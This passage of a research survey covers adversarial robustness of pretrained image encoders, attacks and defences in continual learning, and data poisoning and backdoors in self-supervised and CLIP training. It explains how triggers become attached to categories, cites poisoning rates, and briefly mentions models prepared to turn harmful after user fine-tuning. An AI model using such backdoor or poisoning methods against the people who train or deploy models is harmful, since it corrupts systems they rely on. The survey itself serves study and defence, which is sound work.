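Here $t$ is the caption, $\lambda$ is 10, and $\ell_{\text{text}}$ is InfoNCE with the caption as the match and the batch's other captions as alternatives. The method needs no human labels for the new training, but it depends on a captioning model that has already learned to relate images to language.

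Waseda and colleagues provide a well-matched test of whether text helps. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on ImageNet at 4/255 and measured average accuracy on 16 other datasets under AutoAttack at the same budget:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE with class labels | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6 | 25.8 |

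Labels added about one point of robust accuracy, and captions added more than three without lowering clean accuracy. TeCoA, which uses labels without FARE's loss, had 21.8% robust accuracy but only 43.3% clean accuracy. This suggests that preserving the original features is important for clean accuracy even when text guides the attack.

Waseda and colleagues also removed different kinds of words from the captions. Dropping adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, which they take as evidence that descriptive words matter. But keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, almost the same as full captions. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise, and most of the benefit may come from naming several things in an image.

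The result is less clear for the larger ViT-L/14. QT-AFT averaged 24.66% accuracy under AutoAttack on 12 datasets, slightly below FARE's 25.53%, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Excluding PCAM again reverses the order, putting QT-AFT ahead by 24.3% to 23.5%.

### Repeating CLIP's own training under attack

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, also replace the ImageNet images. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes the image encoder on one million image-text pairs from the web, using CLIP's original contrastive loss. The attack perturbs all 256 images in a batch together to make them harder to match with their texts.

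Web texts are noisy, so the full version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties. One keeps an attacked image's features close to its clean features and to those the original CLIP gives the attacked image. The other does the same for the image's probabilities of matching each text. The feature penalty mainly improved clean accuracy, from 54.27% to 57.50%, and the probability penalty mainly improved AutoAttack accuracy, from 34.94% to 37.40%. With both penalties, AdvFLYP reached 55.84% clean and 37.74% robust accuracy.

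These results are for a ViT-B/32, trained and attacked at 1/255 and averaged over 14 datasets, so they are not comparable with those of QT-AFT. Xing and colleagues ran several other methods in the same setting:

| Training data and guidance | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, no text (FARE) | 59.45 | 20.97 |
| ImageNet, labels (TeCoA) | 51.35 | 32.17 |
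| ImageNet, labels, with both penalties | 54.22 | 33.88 |
| ImageNet, generated captions, with both penalties | – | 36.93 |
| Web images and text, with both penalties (AdvFLYP) | 55.84 | 37.74 |

With the images and penalties unchanged, replacing labels with captions added about three points of robust accuracy. Moving from captioned ImageNet to web pairs added less than one point. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss with only ImageNet's class names, AutoAttack accuracy was 31.23%, slightly below TeCoA's. These results suggest that most of the improvement comes from richer text.

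The web data also seems to preserve clean accuracy better than labelled data does. Fine-tuning on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images without any attacks lowered average clean accuracy from 62.03% to 60.46%, while fine-tuning on the same number of web pairs left it nearly unchanged at 62.14%. The drop from the labelled data is separate from the one adversarial training causes.

Xing and colleagues also tested TGA-ZSR, a defence that uses text to guide the encoder's attention. Its accuracy was 37.93% under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

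### The evidence favours descriptive text

Two independent comparisons, with different encoders and budgets, found that captions produced more robust encoders than class labels did, by 2.5 points in one and about three in the other. Both kept the training images the same, so the text is the most likely cause. The evidence that captions are also better than no text is fairly good, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and it nearly disappears on the largest encoder.

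The 11-point gap between FARE and TeCoA in Xing and colleagues' table should carry less weight, because both Schlarmann and colleagues and Waseda and colleagues found the two methods within about half a point of each other on average at 4/255. In the 1/255 experiment, FARE kept nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy, which suggests it changed the encoder less. The smaller budget, the two-step training attack or other training settings could explain this, and tuning FARE for more robustness might narrow the gap.

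The evidence for class labels alone is weaker. They gave little or no advantage over FARE at 4/255, and TeCoA lost about seven points more clean accuracy than FARE on new datasets.

The best choice also depends on how people will use the encoder. AdvFLYP, like TeCoA, compares only the directions of feature vectors, so their lengths can change during training. This does not matter for zero-shot classification, but it could disrupt a model such as LLaVA if nobody retrains the connecting layers. QT-AFT includes FARE's squared distance, which penalizes changes in both direction and length. For a frozen vision-language model, FARE has the most direct evidence, and QT-AFT is a more promising way than AdvFLYP to add text to the training.

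## What fine-tuning does to a robust model

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is a sequence of two tasks, so a model can forget robustness during fine-tuning, as a continual learner does. People who fine-tune a public encoder rarely have its pretraining data, so they usually cannot repeat the training that made it robust. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes keeping pretrained models robust through fine-tuning as an open challenge.

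### What each kind of fine-tuning preserves

A linear probe leaves the encoder $f$ unchanged, so an attack can move the features no further than it could before. But the probe may rely on features that the attack moves easily. If $w$ contains the probe's weights, an attack changes its score by

$$w^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big).$$

Suppose the encoder has two features and the probe answers "cat" when its score is positive. A clean cat image has feature values of 1 and 2, and an attack can lower the first by 0.2 and the second by 3. A probe trained on clean images might give each feature a weight of 1, for a score of 3 that the attack can lower to −0.2. A probe trained on attacked images can learn to ignore the second feature, which lowers its clean score to 1 but keeps the attack from pushing it below 0.8.

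Ordinary full fine-tuning also changes $f$. Its loss is computed only on clean images, so it doesn't penalize updates that make the features more sensitive to perturbations. When Zhou and Hua trained a network first on PGD examples and last on clean images, its accuracy under PGD was only half that of a network whose features stayed fixed after the first stage. Even an undefended vision transformer has some resistance to very small perturbations. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that this resistance rose and then fell as fine-tuning continued.

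Adversarial full fine-tuning trains all the weights on attacked images from the new task, so it creates robustness for that task even if the encoder had none. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, starting from an ACL encoder instead of random weights added only 3.5 points of accuracy under PGD.

### Robust pretraining and the change of task

In 2021, Fan and colleagues asked whether contrastive pretraining could make an encoder robust enough that its users would need only a standard linear probe. They suspected that the change of task was the main obstacle, so they used pseudo-labels in AdvCL-2021 to address it.

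The table gives their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. "Probe" means a standard linear probe and "full" means adversarial full fine-tuning. For the STL-10 columns, they pretrained the encoders on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, full | STL-10, probe | STL-10, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 42.22 | 46.19 | 19.53 | 21.61 | 22.26 | 33.10 |
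| AP-DPE | 16.07 | 48.13 | 4.17 | 22.53 | – | – |
| RoCL | 28.38 | 47.88 | 8.66 | 22.38 | 18.65 | 29.40 |
| ACL | 39.13 | 49.27 | 16.33 | 23.63 | 25.29 | 32.50 |
| AdvCL-2021 | 42.57 | 49.77 | 19.78 | 24.72 | 25.74 | 34.70 |

AP-DPE, an earlier self-supervised method that doesn't use contrastive learning, had by far the lowest accuracy with a probe, but it beat the supervised encoder on both CIFAR datasets after adversarial full fine-tuning. This fine-tuning narrowed the range of accuracies across all five encoders on CIFAR-10 from 26 points with a probe to at most four.

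Training the probe on attacked images slightly raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-20, by 3.6 points for RoCL, 2.5 for ACL, 2.4 for the supervised encoder and 1.6 for AdvCL-2021. Full adversarial fine-tuning raised RoCL's accuracy by 11.8 points, more than three times as much.

Fan and colleagues describe robustness as "easily forgotten" between pretraining and fine-tuning. But a frozen encoder's weights don't change, so a low score with a probe means that the features it uses were never robust enough for the new classes. The change of task cannot explain the whole gap between the two kinds of fine-tuning, because the supervised encoder had already trained on the CIFAR-10 classes and still gained four points from adversarial full fine-tuning.

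The frozen encoders were less robust on new images. AdvCL-2021 kept 53% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 40% on STL-10, and the supervised encoder's share fell by about the same amount. ACL's share fell less, from 50% to 45%. AdvCL-2021 had the highest clean accuracy on STL-10, at 63.73%. It may have been helped by its pseudo-labels, which came from an ImageNet encoder, because STL-10's images also come from ImageNet.

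Later work improved on these results and offered another explanation for them. Luo and colleagues traced much of the weakness to strong augmentation. On CIFAR-10, their DynACL++ scored within four points as much with a standard probe as it did with adversarial full fine-tuning. DeACL and FARE then obtained robust features from ordinary pretrained encoders, without adversarial contrastive pretraining. FARE was also robust on datasets not used in its fine-tuning, a broader test than the single move to STL-10.

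### Attacks that need only the public encoder

An attacker can download the public encoder that a model was built on. A downstream-agnostic attack, such as Arakelyan and colleagues' backbone attack, uses only that encoder to disrupt an image's features, so the attacker does not need to know which classes the final model will recognise or what data its owner used. A classifier that receives the disrupted features will probably make a mistake, whatever its task. Some of these attacks use the same perturbation for every image.

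These attacks succeed if they cause any error. In May 2026, Lei, Yang and colleagues set a harder goal in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, where the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. The attacker doesn't know the classes, so the target is a chosen picture instead of a class. The attack perturbs other images until the encoder gives them almost the same features as that picture. The classifier receives only the features, so it tends to give all these images the picture's label.

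The researchers tested ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, with three datasets for the attacker and three for the user. Across the nine combinations, between 60.8% and 100% of attacked images received the intended label, averaged over the encoders, and the rate was above 88% in all but one.

Fine-tuning the encoder gave little protection. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL-10 together with their classifiers. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against five of them, and 84% of the time against the sixth. They suggest that fine-tuning changed the encoders' weights very little. However, the test left out W-MSE and MoCoV3, the two encoders that had generally resisted the attack best when frozen.

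None of these encoders had a defence. The attack must move an image's features all the way to those of an unrelated picture, and methods such as FARE train an encoder to prevent large movements. Testing the attack on robust encoders would show how much protection this training gives.

### A defence that claims no loss of accuracy

In February 2026, three of the same researchers, Lei, Yang and Zhang, had proposed a defence against the untargeted attacks. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, they claim that their method, ZePAD, protects models on many tasks after one round of adversarial tuning, without lowering clean accuracy.

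ZePAD combines three encoders, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders trained with different self-supervised methods, and the defender fine-tunes them on attacked images. The fine-tuning loss penalises wrong answers and keeps the distances between the features of attacked images similar to those between the features of clean images. The third encoder trains only on the defender's own clean images. Encoders trained in different ways tend to have different weaknesses, so a perturbation made using one public encoder is less likely to fool all three.

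A confidence rule then combines the answers. If $m_i$ is the highest probability that classifier $i$ gives to any class, its answer receives a weight proportional to

$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}.$$

The rule assumes that networks are most confident on inputs like their training data, so the clean encoder should get more weight on clean images and the tuned encoders more on attacked ones. For example, if the classifiers for the two tuned encoders are each 90% confident and the classifier for the clean encoder is 60% confident, the clean encoder gets about 12% of the total weight.

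The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for 11 public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. The attack is AdvEncoder, a downstream-agnostic method, with a budget of 10/255. ZePAD's adversarial tuning used the same dataset as the test in every column except the last.

| Test dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD | Attacked, ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 |
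|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34 | 93.57 | 22.41 | 78.27 | 78.27 |
| STL-10 | 82.63 | 82.51 | 52.03 | 73.13 | 73.19 |
| Animals-10 | 88.52 | 98.14 | 54.22 | 88.46 | 73.94 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 79.18 | 94.51 | 17.22 | 74.93 | 55.00 |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09 | 73.41 | 33.15 | 62.48 | 51.34 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 66.41 | 94.59 | 13.11 | 86.97 | 59.47 |

Average clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. It rose by 10 to 28 points on the other datasets, probably because the undefended encoders did not receive the extra training on the new data. In one ablation, removing the locally trained encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.01%. Clean accuracy fell for some combinations, including a drop of 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 with the public encoders SupCon and ReSSL.

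The claim that robustness persists is only partly true. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 worked as well for STL-10 as fine-tuning on STL-10 itself, but it lowered accuracy on attacked house-number images from 86.97% to 59.47%.

ZePAD's threat model also assumes a much weaker attacker than usual. In the main experiments, the attacker knows one of the two public encoders. In a setting that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows both, but not the locally trained encoder. ZePAD still averaged 80.05% on CIFAR-10 in that setting. All these tests used existing attacks, none of which was adapted to the complete defence.

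Other results suggest that the attacks were too weak to measure robustness. In the ablation, a combination of three encoders without adversarial tuning kept 59.40% accuracy under attack, even though undefended encoders usually fall to zero under a white-box attack at 8/255. In a comparison on STL-10, a TRADES encoder lost only 0.13 points under AdvEncoder, from 50.79% to 50.66%, whereas the TRADES model on RobustBench loses about 32 points under AutoAttack.

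An adaptive attacker could exploit the confidence rule. If a perturbation makes the clean encoder's classifier 99% confident in a wrong class and leaves the other two classifiers 50% confident, the clean encoder receives 81% of the weight and determines the answer by itself. It would be the natural target because it has no adversarial training, and an attacker without access to it could train a similar encoder as a surrogate. A defender would lose little by dropping the rule, since replacing it with a plain average of the three answers reduced accuracy under attack by only about two points.

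*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* leaves the public encoder unchanged. It trains a robust autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to process each image before it reaches the encoder. This training needs no access to the encoder, but a proper test would still have to attack both networks together.

### Three ways to perturb a language model's tasks

Adapting a language model to a series of tasks extends the same problem beyond two stages. Text also complicates the attack, because it cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding. AdvCL-2026 perturbs these embeddings during training rather than the text. Perturbing a model's internal representations is a common alternative to generating adversarial prompts. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that such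 prompts take a lot of computation to generate and cannot cover every possible attack.

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small language model. The model learned six tasks in order: detecting anger, classifying emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines. Training froze the model's original weights and changed only a small set of added ones.

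AdvCL-2026 has three modules. Two of them use a prototype, which is a running average of the model's features for one task.

- Intra-Smooth finds a small perturbation of the embeddings that raises the loss, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. This is adversarial training in embedding space, applied to a quarter of each batch.
- Proto-Clip penalises features whose cosine similarity to the current task's prototype exceeds 0.8, so that the model does not fit itself too closely to that task.
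- Inter-Align perturbs the embeddings of current examples to move their features towards the previous task's prototype. The model must still answer the current task correctly, which should reduce the distance between the two tasks' features.

The method stores prototypes but no old examples or earlier models. The table gives final average performance and forgetting, both without attacks and as an average over five kinds of perturbation. Performance is accuracy for the four classification tasks and overlap with a reference text for the two writing tasks.

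| Training | Performance | Forgetting | Performance under attack | Forgetting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 55.21 | 3.42 | 37.47 | 8.78 |
| With Intra-Smooth | 55.90 | 2.70 | 43.23 | 4.04 |
| With Proto-Clip | 55.29 | 3.38 | 36.24 | 9.76 |
| With Inter-Align | 55.36 | 2.20 | 39.33 | 5.14 |
| With all three (AdvCL-2026) | 56.64 | 1.50 | 44.22 | 2.76 |
| Replay | 55.61 | 1.70 | 40.85 | 3.89 |
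| Replay with Intra-Smooth | 57.89 | 1.30 | 45.75 | 2.61 |

Without attacks, the full method improved performance by 1.43 points and reduced forgetting from 3.42 to 1.50. Each task had only 200 test examples, so a performance gain this small could be due to chance. The 6.75-point improvement under attack is more convincing.

Most of that improvement came from Intra-Smooth, which added 5.76 points by itself. Proto-Clip alone slightly reduced robustness. Inter-Align helped in this task order, but in another order it lowered performance under PGD from 32.34 to 30.17 and increased forgetting. The full method still reached 42.12 in that order.

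The extra modules may also be unnecessary with good tuning or some old data. Intra-Smooth with a perturbation three times as large scored 56.66 without attacks, with forgetting of 1.55, almost the same as the full method. Replay with Intra-Smooth did better than AdvCL-2026 on all four measures in the table while storing only 40 examples per task.

These results mostly measure resistance to changes that nobody can make by typing. Four of the five tests perturb the embeddings, one of them with random noise. When the researchers replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary, they recovered the original text for all six tasks. The fifth test changes 5% or 10% of the words in the text, using synonyms and typing errors. The reported average combines all five tests, so it does not show how much of the gain carries over to text.

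### Whether language models stay robust through further training

Additional training often makes language models easier to attack, even when it improves their accuracy. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained ten models of 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Each model trained on 600 examples of the target task, either alone or after training on 12,000 examples of a related task. The attacks replaced words with synonyms.

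The extra stage raised the attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. For RoBERTa-large on political bias, the rate rose from 35.5% to 47.4%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Within a model family, the increases were generally smaller for larger models. Results were mixed for the three largest models, where only a small set of added weights were trained.

These models had not been adversarially trained, so they had no robustness from such training to lose. The paper's most direct test of forgetting trains BERT, a small language model, on all three tasks in turn, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data. Its accuracy under attack on hate speech rose from 50.25% just after it learned that task to 52.51% at the end. On political bias, it rose from 48.24% to 48.93%. Unlike in image classifiers, robustness therefore did not collapse.

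There was little robustness to lose, however. Each task has two equally common classes, so these scores are close to chance. At the end, BERT averaged 50.6% under attack when trained with adversarial examples and 49.2% when trained without them. This difference is probably noise, because the table's two results for gender bias, the last task, differ by two to three points even though no training took place between them.

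Turbal and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples helped most on the first task, hate speech. For this attack, however, BERT's final accuracy on that task was lower with them (52.51%) than without them (55.04%).

Continued training also erodes defences against malicious fine-tuning, in which someone deliberately retrains a model to behave harmfully, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why. Even ordinary fine-tuning can trigger an attack. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that an attacker has prepared to behave harmfully only after a user fine-tunes them.

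## Poisoned data in task streams and unlabelled collections

Poisoning corrupts a model's weights by changing its training data, whereas an adversarial example changes only the model's input. A poisoned model can therefore fail on inputs that nobody has altered. If training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ produces a model $f_{\mathcal{D}}$, a test-time attacker chooses $\delta$ in $f_{\mathcal{D}}(x+\delta)$, while a poisoner replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with $\mathcal{D}'$ to influence $f_{\mathcal{D}'}(x)$.

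In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and later adds the trigger to an input. The model works normally without the trigger, so its accuracy on clean inputs does not reveal the attack.

A model that trains once has one dataset, which its owner can check before training starts. A continual learner takes in new data with every task, so an attacker can try to poison the data each time. If its owner discovers the poison late, they may already have deleted the clean data needed to retrain.

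Self-supervised learning uses so much data that people rarely inspect it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) give the example of SEER, an encoder trained on one billion public Instagram images. Checking such a collection by hand would cost about as much as labelling it, the expense that self-supervised learning avoids.

### Poisoning that makes a model forget

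*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) presents a poisoning attack that worsens the forgetting that ordinarily occurs when a model learns a new task. The attacker has a copy of the current model and the data for its next task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which method the owner uses to prevent forgetting. The attack adds noise to the new task's images so that training on them reduces performance on earlier tasks as much as possible. It estimates that damage using rough substitutes for the old images, which it reconstructs from the model.

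A "reckless" attacker tries only to make the model forget earlier tasks, while a "cautious" one also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task, because the model's owner might be monitoring it.

The attacked models were ResNet-18 networks trained with five continual-learning methods, including EWC, that penalise changes to important weights. None of the methods stored old images, and all received the task identity at test time. The table gives backward transfer, the clean-accuracy version of R-BWT, averaged over the five methods, with negative values meaning forgetting.

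| Noise in the last task's images | Split-CIFAR100 | Split-miniImageNet | Split-Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | −3.9 | −3.7 |
| Random, up to 0.1 | −3.2 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
| Cautious BrainWash, up to 0.1 | −8.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |
| Reckless BrainWash, up to 0.1 | −9.3 | −19.8 | −13.6 |
| Random, up to 0.3 | −13.1 | −15.7 | −12.4 |
| Cautious BrainWash, up to 0.3 | −22.1 | −26.3 | −24.9 |
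| Reckless BrainWash, up to 0.3 | −24.7 | −30.5 | −26.2 |

When perturbations were limited to 0.1, random noise did almost no harm, so nearly all the extra forgetting came from the attack's design. At a limit of 0.3, random noise alone caused about half as much forgetting as the reckless attack. Both limits are large compared with the usual test-time budget of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is about 26/255 and 0.3 is about 77/255.

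Even at the smaller limit, the cautious attack lowered average accuracy on the new task by 11 to 20 points, depending on the dataset. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the drop, but there may be no baseline for a new task.

Deleting the old data gave little protection. In a test with EWC on Split-CIFAR100, the attack caused about 28 points of forgetting whether it used real old images or its best reconstructions. Stronger weight penalties reduced the damage only slightly and made the model worse overall. Abbasi and colleagues did not test replay methods. Keeping a few trusted old images would at least let an owner measure the forgetting before deploying the updated model.

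### Poisoning that stops a model from learning

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study "learning blockers", which are attacks on a model's ability to learn new tasks. An attacker can alter the data of the task they want to block or, more unusually, the data of an earlier task. In the second case the blocked task's data is clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

They tested six attacks in 4,480 training runs, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 split into ten tasks of one class each. The MNIST runs used iCaRL. The CIFAR-10 runs also used ER-ACE, another replay method, and DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task. The table groups the attacks by what they alter.

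| Altered data | Effect on accuracy for the blocked task |
|---|---|
| Labels of an earlier task, replaced with the blocked task's label | Falls by up to 62 points on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 |
| Images of an earlier task, replaced with the blocked task's images | Falls by up to 60 points on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, falls in some cases with iCaRL and ER-ACE but not with DER |
| Small perturbations of the blocked task's own images | Falls to near zero on CIFAR-10 with all three methods, with one exception |
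| Small perturbations of the preceding task's images | Mixed on CIFAR-10: many small losses, but also gains, one of more than 20 points |

The near-zero accuracies are weak evidence that an attacker can block future learning. They come from poisoning the current task, and an owner with clean test images for that task would see the failure immediately.

Only the swaps strongly affected a later task, and they are easy to spot. In the label swap, for example, every handwritten "2" in a task might carry the label "9". The real nines arrive later and share that label with the twos. This probably harms iCaRL directly, because iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have the closest average features, and the stored "nines" would include twos.

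The perturbations to a preceding task's data were meant to be subtle and to affect later tasks, but they worked poorly. One version also cut accuracy on the poisoned task by up to 70 points, which would reveal the attack. Kluss and Bunzel describe the perturbations as hard for a person to see, but they allowed a Euclidean length of up to 6. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length is equivalent to changing every value in a CIFAR image by about 28/255.

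### Which attacks on a task stream are defensible

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a defence can guarantee that a model still converges to the right answer. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers learners that update their weights by

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\Big[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big].$$

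Here $L_t$ is the loss on the current task, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the penalty for moving away from the old weights. EWC has this form. The attacker perturbs the data to increase the error over all tasks so far, and the defender chooses $H_t$ to reduce that error.

The theory classifies attacks in three ways, where $T$ is the total number of tasks:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, $K$, grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays fixed.
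- It is unbounded if the average squared size of each perturbation, $M$, grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if $M$ grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the perturbations push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they only add scatter.

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No general guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No general guarantee is possible |
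| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error tends to zero if the defender detects and discards poisoned tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error tends to zero, and a suitable penalty speeds this up |

The impossibility proof uses a learner that estimates a single number. Suppose the true value is 10, each task supplies one noisy measurement, and the new estimate is a weighted average of that measurement and the old estimate. If an attacker adds 1 to every measurement, the estimate tends to 11. A penalty strong enough to make the learner ignore the measurements would prevent this, but it would also stop the learner from correcting a wrong starting guess.

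Scatter can do the same if it is large enough. Averaging $T$ independent measurements reduces their variance by at most a factor of $T$. If the added variance equals the number of tasks, the average still has a variance of at least 1, whether there are 100 tasks or 10,000, so more tasks don't help.

The paper's abstract says that no defence succeeds when an attacker poisons a linear proportion of tasks in these ways. The proof is narrower, covering only specially constructed problems in which the attacker poisons every task. It does not settle what happens when the attacker poisons one task in ten, and it does not cover learners that can consult trusted stored examples.

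Against infrequent attacks, a defender could look for sudden jumps in the weights. But a jump might come from a poisoned task or from an honest task repairing earlier damage. Hu and Duan compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is unusually high, the learner discards both tasks. They prove that the final error is at most of order

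$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon_d\,T},$$

where $\epsilon_d$ is the allowed probability that the detector raises a false alarm. With five poisoned tasks, for example, ten times as many tasks would cut this bound to a tenth.

Against frequent, bounded and non-shifted attacks, the defence strengthens the penalty in the directions where the data is most sensitive to poison. The attack's contribution to the error already falls in proportion to $1/T$ under an existing penalty similar to EWC. The new penalty reduces that contribution further by preventing one sensitive direction from dominating it. The proof covers only the special case where the protected directions stay the same over time.

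Both guarantees assume linear regression, one set of true weights shared by all tasks, and an attacker who changes only the labels. BrainWash attacks infrequently, poisoning a single task, but neither guarantee applies because it changes images and targets a deep network. Class-incremental learning also fits the theory poorly because a new class legitimately changes what the network must learn. A detector could mistake that change for an attack.

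Hu and Duan's experiments go beyond these assumptions. They poisoned ten of 100 tasks, and their detector found all ten, both with a linear layer on a frozen vision transformer and with a small network trained from scratch. iCaRL resisted these occasional attacks better than EWC, probably because its stored examples were clean, but it did worse when attacks were frequent. Applying the detector exactly to a large network would be impractical because it stores three matrices, each with an entry for every pair of weights. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, that is more than 300 trillion numbers. A diagonal approximation would need only a few numbers per weight.

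### How a trigger becomes attached to a category without labels

In supervised learning, a poisoner can put the wrong label on images that contain the trigger. Unlabelled data has no labels to change, so Saha and colleagues added the trigger, a patch, only to images from one category, such as Rottweilers. The encoder learns to give two views of the same image similar features. A patch that looks the same in both views makes this easier, so the encoder learns to detect it. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder also learns to associate its features with theirs. A classifier later trained on the encoder's features, using clean, labelled images, then labels almost any image with the patch as a Rottweiler.

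Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the connection with a simplified model. Suppose the features of an image $x$ with trigger $r$ are a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$. The similarity between two views of the poisoned image is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)^{\top}f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+)+f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\big],$$

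where the plus sign marks the second view. Training increases this sum, and its last part rises when the trigger's features move closer to those of the category. With $\alpha=0.5$, that part carries half of the total weight. Real encoders mix features in this way only approximately.

Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 images, half of the target category and 0.5% of ImageNet-100. They trained a linear probe on 1% of the labelled data and added the trigger to the test images. The table shows how many of the 4,950 test images from other categories the probe assigned to the target, averaged over ten targets. MSF, like BYOL, matches views without pushing other images away. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods. Jigsaw learns to reorder pieces of an image, and RotNet learns to predict an image's rotation.

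| Pretraining | Clean accuracy after poisoning (%) | Errors towards target, clean encoder | Errors towards target, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV2 | 50.1 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 61.6 | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 60.1 | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2 | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 20.3 | 49 | 63 |

Poisoning did not lower clean accuracy for the three methods that match views. The attack succeeded on 9% to 29% of images with these methods but had little effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, as the explanation predicts. An experiment in which the trigger appeared in only one of the two views supports the explanation more directly, since MoCoV2's errors towards the target fell from 461 to 52. BYOL's errors ranged from 289 to 3,682 depending on the target and trigger. With only 0.05% of the data poisoned, the attack on MoCoV2 had almost no effect.

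Captions make poisoning much easier. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP models trained on three million images with captions from the web. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01%, created a backdoor that succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification. Poisoning three pairs made a model assign the attacker's chosen label to one particular test image in 40% of trials. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Saha and colleagues, because an attacker who writes the captions can name the target category.

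Later attacks overcame some limitations of the first ones. Li and colleagues used a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which survives cropping better than a patch. Poisoning 1% of the data gave success rates of 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. (The abstract gives at least 99% for CIFAR-10, which the main results do not support.) *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that the attacker doesn't need labels either. Its attack finds groups of similar images to poison, which was much more effective than poisoning images at random.

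### Removing a backdoor

One remedy is to distil the poisoned encoder into a new one using clean unlabelled images. The new encoder is not trained on images containing the trigger, so it is unlikely to learn to associate the trigger with the target class. After an attack that poisoned 1% of the data, Saha and colleagues used this method to reduce the number of images MoCoV2 wrongly assigned to the target class from 1,683 to 38. But they needed a quarter of ImageNet-100 that they could trust to be clean, and accuracy on clean images still fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the dataset, it fell to 32.1%.

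PatchSearch, introduced by Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, needs no trusted data:

1. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups the images into clusters by their features.
2. For a sample of images, PatchSearch finds the small region that most affects which cluster the image belongs to. It pastes that region onto other images and counts how many move to the same cluster. A trigger moves many of them, while an ordinary piece of an image usually moves few.
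3. The highest-scoring regions serve as examples for a classifier that searches the whole dataset for poisoned images.
4. The defender removes the images it finds and trains a new encoder on the rest.

The next table gives results for a vision transformer pretrained using MoCoV3 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. i-CutMix augments the data by pasting pieces of other images into each training image, which discourages the encoder from relying on any one small region.

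| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
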